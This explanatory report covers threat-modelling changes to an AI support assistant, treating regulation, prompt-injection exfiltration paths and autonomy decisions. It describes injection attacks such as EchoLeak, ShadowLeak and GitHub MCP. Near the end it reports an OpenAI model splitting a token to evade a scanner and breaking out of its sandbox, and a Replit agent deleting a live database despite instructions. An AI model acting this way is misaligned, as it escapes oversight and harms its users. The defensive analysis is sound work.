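Providers also have some control over the comparison, because they choose how broadly to describe the system in the first assessment, and a change they planned for there isn't a substantial modification. This rewards planning ahead, but it could also tempt providers to describe future functions loosely. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on these points. Schnurr warns against a low threshold for substantial modification, which would turn many ordinary users of AI into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series his paper belongs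 to, and companies like these have an interest in a high threshold.

### Product security law, NIST and Singapore

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Its Article 13 requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and use the results at every stage from planning to maintenance. They must also update the assessment "as appropriate" while they support the product, which leaves the timing of updates largely to them. These duties apply from 11 December 2027. Some detailed standards were still drafts in July 2026, including ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026).

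This law would cover the accounting firm's installed software but not an assistant for its own staff, because that isn't a product on the market. It also mostly wouldn't cover an assistant sold purely as an online service, unless the service is part of how a product works.

The clearest rule on timing comes from NIST, the US government's standards institute. Under control CM-4 in its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), an organisation analyses the security and privacy impact of a change "prior to change implementation". Under RA-3, it updates its risk assessment after significant changes and at intervals it chooses. US federal agencies must apply the controls selected for their systems, while private firms can adopt them voluntarily. NIST wrote the controls for information systems in general, so they cover removing a safeguard as well as adding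 a component. However, the organisation decides which types of change go through formal control.

NIST began its 2026 work on AI agents in January, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a non-binding request for information from the public on how to secure them.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* the same month. It recommends that organisations assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent, considering its access to sensitive data and outside systems, its autonomy, and whether its actions can be reversed. They should keep monitoring the agent after deployment. These are the right factors for the email tool and the unread replies, but a team has to recognise that adding either to a running assistant calls for a new assessment.

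### The duties side by side

The last column applies each text to the accounting firm's three planned changes: the email tool, the unread replies and the 40 customer firms.

| Text | When to assess | Named trigger | Force | Would it cover the three changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI standard and UK government code, on settings and connections | While deciding to build, and at any later stage | A new or changed setting, an outside component, a connection to another system | Voluntary | Email tool: yes. Unread replies: if a setting controls them. Customer firms: only through their settings |
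| The same texts, on major updates | At the update | A "major" update, which they don't define | Voluntary, and only a recommendation | Perhaps all three, but through testing |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Throughout the system's life | None, because the duty is continuous | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably none |
| EU AI Act, substantial modification | After an unplanned change | An effect on compliance or on the intended purpose | The same | Probably none |
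| Cyber Resilience Act | From planning to maintenance | Updates "as appropriate" | Binding for products sold in the EU from December 2027 | Customer firms: possibly, depending on how the firm sells the assistant |
| NIST controls | Before a change, and at chosen intervals | Any change the organisation controls | Binding on US federal agencies, otherwise voluntary | All three, if the firm counts them as changes |
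| Singapore's framework | Before deployment, then through monitoring | The agent's access, autonomy and reversibility | Voluntary | Email tool and unread replies: yes. Customer firms: less clearly |

### How a change can comply and go unexamined

The email tool is the best covered of the three changes. Under the ETSI standard, it is a connection to another system, involves new settings, and may bring in an outside component. But the standard is weak on when the assessment must happen. A firm could assess the tool's permissions on the day it goes live and still claim to have followed the standard, even if an engineer had been testing with real customer emails for three weeks. NIST's control is better because it requires the analysis before the change, but it would cover that testing only if the firm counted giving the engineer a working login as a change.

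In the example of the unread replies, removing the approval step is a changed setting if someone turns it off in the software, but not if the support lead tells her staff to approve routine replies without opening them. ETSI's provision on human oversight should help, since the firm relies on employees reading the drafts. But a firm that stops relying on them can argue that oversight is no longer one of its controls and that the provision therefore doesn't apply.

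COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out that the AI Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026 despite the postponement. They include telling people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, which probably covers customers who receive replies that no employee has read. The firm could add a line to each email, have its lawyer approve it and believe it had dealt with the legal side of the change, but the line wouldn't stop an injected instruction.

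None of the texts mentions the step from one customer organisation to several. Adding a customer to the login system counts as a new setting, so the firm could follow provision 3.1.1 by assessing the settings of its 40 customers one at a time. Each assessment could be sound and still leave out the memory, logs and search that all 40 share.

The new customers can also change the assistant's legal position. Suppose one uses it to sort job applications that arrive by email. Employment is a high-risk area, and Schnurr explains that a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can become its provider under the Act. The accounting firm might then have to help that customer comply, even though it never changed the product.

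Only recommendations cover changes that a supplier makes to a model without notice. ETSI recommends that developers and operators both monitor for gradual changes in behaviour, and that developers help operators evaluate model changes, for example through early access and fixed versions. If a supplier offers neither, the model can change while the operator's own settings stay the same, which leaves the operator no changed setting to assess.

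These texts also don't specify how thorough an assessment has to be. A note of "Reviewed, no new risks" might satisfy an auditor even if the reviewer spent ten seconds on it. The accounting firm's tickets take little extra work and are better evidence because they record what the firm considered and who confirmed it.

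## Before an existing system gets a new tool

Eight months after launch, the accounting firm's product manager asks for the email tool. Employees currently copy each finished draft into their mail program. He wants the assistant to fill in the recipient, subject and text, so that an employee only has to read the message and press "approve". The risk comes from what the assistant can already read. Reviewers who examined only the mail connection would probably pass it, since the firm has sent email for twenty years and runs its mail server well.

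### The lethal trifecta

The best-known account of this problem is by Simon Willison, a software developer who helped to coin the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous together:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry data out.

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of tool calls towards a goal. If an agent can read private data, read untrusted content and send information outside the system, an outsider can plant an instruction in that content that makes the agent fetch private data and send it to them. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents this attack. The support assistant has read private data and strangers' emails since launch, and the email tool would let it send that data out.

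Willison argues that people who assemble an agent from ready-made tools can easily create the trifecta, because the danger arises only once the tools are combined. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated in 2025 on ChatGPT's research agent, which was connected to a Gmail mailbox and could browse the web. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that included it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own security software might have recorded nothing.

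In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison writes that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest capability to remove without making the system much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, uses fixed rules to limit outbound requests. Planted instructions can still distort an answer in that mode, but there are fewer ways for data to get out.

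The trifecta covers only data theft. If a forum post makes the assistant email customers a link to a fake login page, customers may lose their passwords even though the assistant has leaked no private data.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more kinds of harm. It lists three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
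- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change something or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says an agent should do at most two of three things in one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. Each session starts with nothing from earlier work in the prompt. An agent that needs to do all three in one session shouldn't run autonomously. It needs supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check.

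Meta's main example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies, much like the support assistant with its new tool. The assistant could process emails only from trusted senders, work without sensitive data, or send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the message. Only the last option, a person's check, suits the accounting firm. Its support desk has to answer people it doesn't know, and it can't explain a double charge without seeing the invoices. Limiting replies to trusted recipients doesn't work either, because the customer who receives the reply may have planted the instruction. The product manager has already proposed having a person check replies, so his plan meets the rule.

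A system that follows Meta's rule can still go wrong. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule's coverage of changes as well as leaks. He then corrected himself in a forum comment, posting as simonw (2025). Meta's diagram had labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things "safe", but he wrote that it isn't, even without private data. A how-to assistant that can send mail but has no customer records could still send out false tax advice. Meta also says that the rule doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

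Looking at only one session leaves another gap, because the staff notes carry text from one case to the next. A session in May might seem to contain no untrusted input but still include an email that an employee pasted into the notes in March.

### Counting the paths

A team can turn the trifecta into a rough count of what it has to examine:

paths ≤ untrusted sources × private stores × outbound channels

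The first version of the assistant read three outside sources and four private stores but had no outbound channel, so it had 3 × 4 × 0 = 0 paths. Adding the email tool gives it 3 × 4 × 1 = 12 paths. The team can state each path in a sentence, such as "an instruction in an attachment makes the assistant take data from the invoices and send it by email".

This is a count of paths, not flaws, before any controls are taken into account. Some paths are harmless, such as one that sends a customer his own invoice, and the count doesn't measure how bad the others would be. A system with a count of zero can still cause other harm, such as by writing a confident but wrong draft.

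Because these numbers multiply, the same change can also need more attention later. A new document source added no paths before the system had the email tool, but each one adds four afterwards. A second outbound channel would double the total to 24.

The result depends on what the team counts. The staff notes contain outsiders' text, so they are an untrusted source as well as a private store, which makes 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 paths. Outbound channels are easier to miss because many of them aren't called tools. Willison counts any web request, an image that loads, and even a link a user might click. His collection describes a 2025 attack on the note-taking service Notion in which the agent put a client list into a web search. In another attack, from July 2026, a researcher got personal details out of Claude through its choice of which links to follow. Anthropic has since closed that route.

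At the accounting firm, the approval screen could become such a channel if it showed each message as the customer would see it, with formatting and images. A planted instruction could put a customer's bank details into an image's web address, and the screen would request that address as soon as the employee opened the message. The data would leave before she had decided whether to approve it. This second channel would double the count to 32, and a plain-text screen would bring it back to 16.

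Splitting the work between two assistants can bring the count to zero. One could answer general questions by email with no access to private data, and the other could draft answers about accounts with no way to send them. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance favouring this kind of separation from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training organisation. The product manager objects that most questions involve an account, so the split would rarely save his staff the copying. It would also work only if no text passed from one assistant to the other.

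### How often agents follow planted instructions

The model may not refuse a planted instruction. In two sets of tests published in 2026, the success rates of such attacks ranged from 0% to 81%.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 215 scenarios. In each one, a user makes an ordinary request, and the agent encounters text planted in one of 24 business services, such as a mailbox or customer database. Another model writes the planted text and can rewrite it after a failure, for up to five attempts. Some attacks change the recipient of a message. For example, a false note in a customer's record might say that account summaries now go to a different address. Attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash.

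The researchers call these rates an upper bound because they counted partial successes and had used one of the models to filter the scenarios beforehand. They work for a company, StackOne, and present their own filter for planted text, so they have some interest in alarming results. Still, the rates differ enough between models that the choice of model matters. Attacks that tried to widen a task almost never worked when the user had set explicit bounds, such as asking for an update to the description only.

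The 0% comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in its coding tool. The tool ran in "auto mode", where an automatic check replaces most requests for the user's permission. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that such a check could stop a malicious software package that a project's instructions tell the agent to run.

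Even taken at face value, zero successes in 720 independent attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who sent the accounting firm 500 hostile emails would have about an 87% chance of at least one success. The actual uncertainty is wider because attempts within one scenario resemble each other. The firm's assistant also isn't a coding tool and doesn't have auto mode.

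Fixed tests can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* summarises a 2025 study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere that attacked 12 published defences. Attack success rates against most of them had originally been reported as near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time, and the 500 participants in a competition defeated all 12. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's newer models would fail in the same way, but there is little evidence that they wouldn't, because few studies in the survey by Baek and colleagues test defences against attackers who adapt.

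The accounting firm can therefore use a resistant model to make successful attacks rarer, but it shouldn't remove an attack path from its list just because the model will probably refuse. The supplier may also replace the model.

### The session, step by step

The session takes place while the tool is still a proposal, before the administrator gives any engineer a login to the mail server. The lead engineer, the support lead, the product manager and the person who runs the mail server attend. They bring the current diagram, the assumption record and the tool's definition, and set aside an hour and a half.

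The team starts by checking what the tool can read and change. The product manager only wants it to send messages, but the supplier's standard mail connection can also search the mailbox, forward and delete messages, and set up forwarding rules. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that approving a familiar service isn't the same as approving every action it offers. The team removes everything except sending, and records the tool's owner and expected effect.

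Next they decide whose permissions the tool will use. The SANS and Amazon specialists recommend that an agent acting for a person never retrieve a record that person couldn't open in the normal application. This limit is sensible but doesn't help much here, because support employees can open every customer's records. Using an employee's login would also expose the assistant to everything she receives. PromptArmor, a security company, makes this point in a guide to Microsoft's agent Copilot Cowork, which inherits every channel through which its user receives untrusted content.

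OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to its task. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. The accounting firm gives the tool its own account, which can send only from the support address and only for a case that an employee has open.

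The team then asks what the firm could undo. OpenAI suggests finding the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing an agent can do before someone or something else makes an independent decision. Nobody can reliably recall an email, so without approval the maximum completed effect would be a leaked invoice, while with approval it is a queued message that an employee can delete. OpenAI adds that approving the email doesn't undo the agent's access to sensitive records or block other ways for data to leave, which is why the approval screen matters.

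The team then updates the assumption record. The assistant's account is no longer read-only, and its server now has a route to the outside, so the team reconsiders every threat it ruled out on those grounds. The tool also conflicts with the "never do" limit on the assistant sending anything itself, so the team changes that limit to "never send a message that an employee hasn't approved", and the product manager signs the change. The assumption that an employee reads every draft still holds, but it now has to cover the recipient too, because the assistant will propose one. Employees used to choose the recipient themselves by replying in their mail program.

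With these changes on the table, the team follows the paths with the worst outcomes first and looks for limits outside the model:

| Path | Limit and what enforces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's email makes the assistant send invoices to an address in the email | The mail software takes the recipient from the account record on the open case, and the model can't supply one | Someone may have broken into the customer's mailbox |
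| An attachment makes the assistant quote staff notes to the customer | The lookup software leaves the notes out of any draft that the tool can send | Employees must send replies that need the notes by hand |
| A forum post makes the assistant send a link to a fake login page | The mail software deletes links to every site except the firm's own | False advice in plain words |
| Any source makes the assistant hide data in an image's address | The approval screen and the sent message use plain text | Someone may turn formatting on later |

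Leaving out the notes removes one source and one store, so the count falls from 16 to 3 × 3 × 1 = 9.

These limits follow a pattern that the SANS and Amazon specialists consider the most critical for agents, in which software refuses every tool call unless a rule allows it. An SC Media article by an author at the security company Sophos describes a stricter form, in which a separate program holds the login and makes the call in a fixed format, so the model can choose only the tool and its inputs. The author found no single project that provides all of this for agents in general, but a small firm can write it for one email function.

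A team should also check who controls each approved destination and whether it passes requests on to others. Willison's collection includes a 2025 attack on an agent from the sales-software company Salesforce. The company's list of approved image sources still contained an expired web domain, so researchers registered it and received the data themselves.

The employee's approval still matters for what the table leaves open, but how well it works depends on what she sees. OpenAI wants approvers to see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. The accounting firm's screen therefore shows the full text and every recipient, including blind copies. But people do miss things. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

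The team plans two sets of tests before it finishes the threat model. First, an engineer bypasses the model and calls the tool directly, once with a stranger's address, once with an outside link and once without approval. All three calls must fail, and the result should be the same on every run because no language model is involved. Then the team puts hostile instructions into ordinary support emails, as OpenAI recommends, and checks what reaches the mail server. It runs each email several times because about a third of the successful attacks in Dingeto and Leeney's tests had failed on the first attempt.

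The team releases the tool in stages. For the first two weeks, it delivers only to a test mailbox and uses invented customers. Three employees then use it on real cases for a month, and if nothing goes wrong, the rest of the support desk starts using it. The SANS and Amazon specialists want at least 30 days of normal activity before a team tunes its alerts, but Help Net Security points out that the riskiest agents are running during that time. Limiting the tool to three employees reduces what can go wrong in that period.

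The firm also needs a way to turn the tool off. OpenAI treats stopping an agent and withdrawing its credentials as separate steps, because a login the agent has already passed to another service may still work after the agent stops. The person who runs the mail server tries both steps during the test period.

### Would a review have found the known cases?

Three documented cases give some evidence on whether a session before the connection would help. The best known is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider's email could make Copilot collect internal data and put it into the address of an image, which then loaded automatically on the user's screen. Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which deployed a full fix in May, before the public disclosure in June (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while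 the US vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

Copilot couldn't send email, but images gave it an outbound channel that reviewers would have missed if they had counted only tools. Microsoft seems to have known about this channel already, because it filtered incoming instructions, removed outside links from answers and blocked images from unapproved sites. The attack got past all three controls, and it evaded the image block by using an approved Microsoft service that would fetch outside pages. A review would probably have led to the same controls, and only hostile testing would have found the holes in them.

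The GitHub case of May 2025 is better evidence for reviewing early. GitHub hosts software projects, and its tool server lets an agent work on them. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes a test in which an outsider files a bug report on a user's public project and plants text in it. When the user asks his agent to look at the open reports, the text makes it read his private projects and publish their contents. The details leaked in the test included a salary.

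The GitHub MCP server's code had no bug to fix, and none of the tools was malicious. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach private projects because the server worked through the user's own account. One connection supplied the private data, the untrusted content and a way to send the data out. Anyone who had listed what the server could read and write before connecting it would have seen this attack path. However, a single developer often connects such a server without holding a threat-modelling session. Invariant Labs recommends limiting each session to one project and enforcing that limit outside the model, and it sells software that does this.

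The 2026 case concerns Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a user's Microsoft files and messages. Microsoft's documentation said that it asks for permission before sending an email or posting in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. In May, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the agent could message the user herself without approval. Those messages could load outside images, so opening one could send an attacker links to download her files. The attack used text planted in a file of instructions that she had added to the agent. It worked in all five trials, although each capability was harmless by itself.

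Reviewers could have found this path by asking where each message would appear and what that screen would load. They would have missed it if they had relied on the approval promised in the documentation. Microsoft had fixed a leak through images in a related product a year earlier, so the knowledge was available inside the company. The case is a good argument for reviewing each new combination, even when its parts have already passed a review.

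All three cases were demonstrations by companies that sell security products. Such paths are also easier to see in hindsight, and nobody has counted the reviews that missed something. The Sophos author calls the threat "still mostly theory" because the best-known examples are research. He also cites a Google study that found 32% more malicious injection attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025. The cases show that a review could have found such paths in time, but not how often reviews do.

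### Tools that change after approval

The firm approved a tool with one function, but its supplier can add others. OpenAI warns that a connection that is read-only today may gain a new write action or destination after an update. It advises teams to keep these additions off until the owner reviews them. Suppose an update restores the mailbox search that the team removed. The mailbox contains both strangers' emails and private ones, so it adds a source and a store, and the count rises from 9 to 4 × 4 × 1 = 16. Nobody at the firm has edited a file, so the merge check detects no change to the code.

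A tool's description can change too, and an attacker who controlled the supplier could hide instructions in it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify a compromise through an update channel as persistent because it stays in the component after a conversation ends.

The accounting firm keeps a copy of the function's approved definition, including its name, inputs and description, beside the firm's code. Each time the assistant starts, the firm's own software compares this copy with the supplier's version and refuses any function that differs. The lead engineer then reviews the difference and either rejects it or treats it as a new tool. Even a spelling correction by the supplier triggers this review, which can be inconvenient, but employees can copy drafts by hand until he finishes.

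The comparison can't detect a change in a service's behaviour if its definition stays the same. For example, if the mail service began to generate previews for web addresses in outgoing messages, it would contact those addresses itself, but its definition wouldn't change. The firm therefore repeats its direct tests of the mail software after every supplier announcement and at each six-monthly check of the assumption record.

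Agents can also pick up new instructions without any change to their tools. PromptArmor found that Copilot Cowork automatically loads instruction files from a folder in each user's online storage, where administrators have limited oversight of them. If the accounting firm lets employees add instruction files to its assistant, it should treat the folder that holds them as another untrusted source, because an employee may copy a file from a stranger's website.

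## Before a system is given more autonomy

Five months after the email tool went live, the accounting firm's support desk approves about 2,000 messages a day. Many answer the same few questions, so the product manager proposes sending those replies without anyone reading them first. This would give the assistant more autonomy, which is how much a system does, and for how long, without a person approving its actions.

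Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its abilities. An agent that can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised, and one with many tools has little if it must check with its user before acting. The session on the email tool therefore didn't settle whether the assistant may use it unsupervised.

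### The parts of autonomy

A team can raise an agent's autonomy in at least six ways. Each one takes away something that the threat model may rely on:

| Change | At the accounting firm | What the threat model can no longer assume |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer approval steps | Routine replies go out unread | An employee can stop a bad message |
| Longer runs | The assistant handles a whole case over several days | An employee sees the case between messages |
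| Automatic starts | An incoming email starts a run, or a timer does at 7 a.m. | Someone has opened the case and is at her desk |
| Persistent memory | The assistant keeps its own notes on each customer | Planted text stops with the case unless it reaches the staff notes |
| Creating other agents | The assistant passes long attachments to a second agent | One account, one log and one set of limits cover everything |
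| A more capable model | The supplier's next model replaces the current one | The new model will react to limits as the old one did |

These changes often happen together. If the system answers routine emails as soon as they come in, employees no longer approve the replies or open the cases. But the email tool can send only for a case that an employee has open. An engineer would have to loosen that limit to make the new feature work, and might not notice that it was a security control.

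### Where published scales draw the line

Scales of automation are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote undersea work. Two recent scales are more useful for AI agents.

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, explains its four scopes with an agent that arranges meetings. In scope 1, the agent reads people's calendars and suggests a time. In scope 2, it can also send the invitation, but only after the user approves. In scope 3, the user asks for a meeting and the agent books the best slot without checking back. In scope 4, the agent books a meeting without being asked, after learning from the summary of a video call that six people agreed to meet on Friday.

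AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI* places a system in scope 3 or higher if it can change anything without a person approving that specific action. An employee who ticks "approve all routine replies from now on" hasn't approved a specific action, so a system that sends replies on that basis is no longer in scope 2.

The accounting firm's first assistant was in scope 1, and the email tool moved it to scope 2. Letting it send replies that no employee has read would put it in scope 3 if an employee still started each run. If incoming emails start the runs, it looks more like scope 4, where agents begin work in response to events. The firm could still argue for scope 3, because AWS also allows a workflow that people manage to start a scope 3 run, and the firm could claim that its case system is one. In either scope, strangers would decide when and how often the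 assistant runs.

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. From least autonomy to most, an operator directs the work, a collaborator shares it, and a consultant gives advice. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can read the log and press an emergency off-switch. An employee who requests a draft and approves it is close to an operator. When the system sends a routine reply that nobody reads, she becomes an observer, so a change the product manager saw as one step skips three levels.

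*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a scale whose top level, above acting alone, is for agents that can delegate limited authority to other agents. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) sort uses into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure. They put drafting that a person reviews in the lowest tier, so the assistant leaves that tier once nobody reviews its drafts. They also warn against relying on low-tier safeguards in riskier uses.

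Together, these scales suggest holding a full session whenever a change removes an approval, lets something other than an employee start a run, or lets the agent delegate. They are less helpful for changes within a level. An assistant that sends 50 replies a day without review is in the same scope as one that sends 500, and a system's rating on both scales stays the same when the supplier releases a stronger model.

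Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or surroundings could invalidate the certificate, although minor changes would get a quicker renewal. A firm can adopt the same rule without an outside body by recording which model, tools and limits its decision about autonomy applies to.

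### What an approval step is worth

The accounting firm can estimate what it would lose by removing approval:

harmful messages a day = emails a day × share of drafts that are harmful × share of those that reviewers miss

Suppose one draft in 1,000 is harmful. At 2,000 emails a day, the assistant writes two harmful drafts a day. The harm rate and the first two catch rates below are assumptions, because the firm hasn't measured them yet.

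| Harmful drafts that reviewers catch | Harmful messages a day with approval | Harmful messages a day without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 2 | Tenfold |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | Double |
| 13.6% | 1.7 | 2 | About 16% |

The last row uses the share of Anthropic's paid testers who refused a clearly dangerous command. Those testers weren't checking emails, so the row only illustrates how little an approval step might achieve.

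People stop paying attention to requests when they see too many, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission requests. That rate doesn't show that they are careless, because if one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9%. The firm needs to know how many of the harmful drafts its staff stop, which it can't learn from a count of approvals.

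A low catch rate suggests the desk would lose little by dropping approval, but it is just as good a reason to repair the approval step. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists ways such steps can fail. A screen may show "Update customer record" while hiding a direct change to a live database. An attacker may submit a dangerous request during a busy hour, or on a Friday afternoon if the system automatically approves requests that nobody answers. The paper recommends rejecting requests that time out. An AI model produced the list and an expert reviewed it, so it shows possible failures but not how common they are. The firm can still check its own screen for each of them in a few minutes.

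Removing approval for some messages can also improve the checking of others. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 emails are routine and go wrong as often as the rest. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful messages, sending those 500 without approval raises the number that get through from 0.2 a day to 0.65. But if tired reviewers catch 50% now and would catch 70% with fewer drafts to read, the number falls slightly, from 1 a day to 0.95. The weakest assumption is that staff would read the remaining drafts more carefully, because they might get more work instead.

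Anthropic offers auto mode as an alternative to constant approval requests. In the company's own tests, auto mode's automatic check let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. With so few cases, the true share could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### Longer runs

An agent that takes 50 actions unattended, each with a 0.1% chance of going wrong, has about a 5% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999^50). With 500 actions, the chance is about 39%. The calculation assumes that each action fails independently of the others.

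Attacks break that assumption. If a forum post with a planted instruction feeds into 50 replies, they may all go wrong together. The average number of failures over a year could stay the same, but a desk that expected an occasional bad message would get 50 in an hour. Because attackers choose what they send, the firm can't use a failure rate from ordinary mail to predict how the assistant will handle hostile mail. An attacker who finds a wording that works can also use it again the next day.

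Even without an attacker, each step in a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes this point with an internal model that was trying to get other systems' private answers to a problem. A scanner blocked the model's request because it contained a login token. The model then split the token into two pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. A reviewer who sees one action at a time can also miss such a sequence.

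### Autonomy that rises without a release

Users can give an agent more autonomy without anyone changing the software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Part of the gap may reflect which users keep using the product, but the rise was gradual, which suggests growing trust.

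Anthropic also timed how long the agent worked before it stopped or someone interrupted it. The longest 0.1% of these runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, so new models can't fully explain it. The typical run stayed at about 45 seconds, so a team tracking only that figure would have missed the change.

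Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in as they gain experience. It argues against rules that require approval of every action, because these add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

Anthropic sells the agent, but its argument is reasonable for programming, where people can test a change and undo it. It is weaker for a support desk, where an employee can't step in after a message has been sent. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its service are irreversible, and its example of one is an email to a customer. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of the actions, and Anthropic can't see what happens to them afterwards.

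At the accounting firm, the same drift might start with a button that approves ten messages at once. Staff would need nearly 17 hours a day to read 2,000 messages for 30 seconds each. If the approval log shows that they spend only three hours, they are spending about five seconds on each message, and the assistant already has much of the autonomy that the product manager is asking for. The firm adds a threshold to its assumption record, so that a median approval time under ten seconds triggers a session, as a new permission would.

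### Memory, helper agents and new models

At design review, the firm decided against giving the assistant its own memory. The product manager now wants it to remember what each customer has already tried. Text planted in that memory would persist, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Thinker to Society* that it can also get past filters that check only the current request. Employees who read every message have a chance to notice when the planted text takes effect, but they will lose that chance once routine replies go out unread.

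AWS's governance framework recommends four limits on memory:

- an expiry date for stored context;
- read-only memory for agents in scopes 1 and 2;
- separate memory for each user, task or security boundary;
- a checksum or signature that reveals unauthorised changes.

The checksum detects edits made to the memory from outside, but if a customer's email leads the assistant to write a false note, the assistant saves it in the normal way and the checksum matches. Expiry and separation help more here because they limit how long the note lasts and which cases it can reach.

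Helper agents bring a different problem, because a task from another agent arrives where a user's request normally would, so every task looks authorised to the helper. Anthropic therefore checks tasks in Claude Code when the main agent hands them over, while they can still be compared with what the user asked for. It checks again when the results come back, since the helper may have read planted text in the meantime. Helpers also multiply approval requests. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a five-agent workflow turns one operation into five, and no single screen shows all the steps. The accounting firm decides that the assistant may not create other agents, and enforces this by leaving out the function that would do it.

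Switching to a new model doesn't change the system diagram, but the new model may try harder to get past the limits around it. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped when their sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, blocked them. The long-running model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox and found one. A firm whose limits have held for a year has evidence about the models it used that year, but a new model may still get past those limits.

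While an employee read every message, it was enough for the firm to run the saved cases and amend the threat model for each new model version. Once some replies go out unread, the firm sends all replies back to the approval queue when the supplier announces a new version, until the tests pass. The supplier may also update the model without notice, so the firm runs a small set of the saved cases every night. If the new model can work for much longer or use a computer more freely, the team holds a threat-modeling session even if the tests pass, because saved support emails don't test what a model does when a limit blocks it.

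### When the problems came to light

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his project's live database, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company announced that it would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. In a threat-modelling session before the agent got access to live data, participants could have asked what enforced Lemkin's ban on changes, which was only an instruction to the model.

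OpenAI had tested its long-running model beforehand, but the tests were designed for models that worked for shorter periods and missed the new behaviour. In one exercise, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The public project's instructions were to post results on GitHub, and the model broke out of its sandbox to do so. OpenAI then paused internal access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI replayed earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and then restored limited access.

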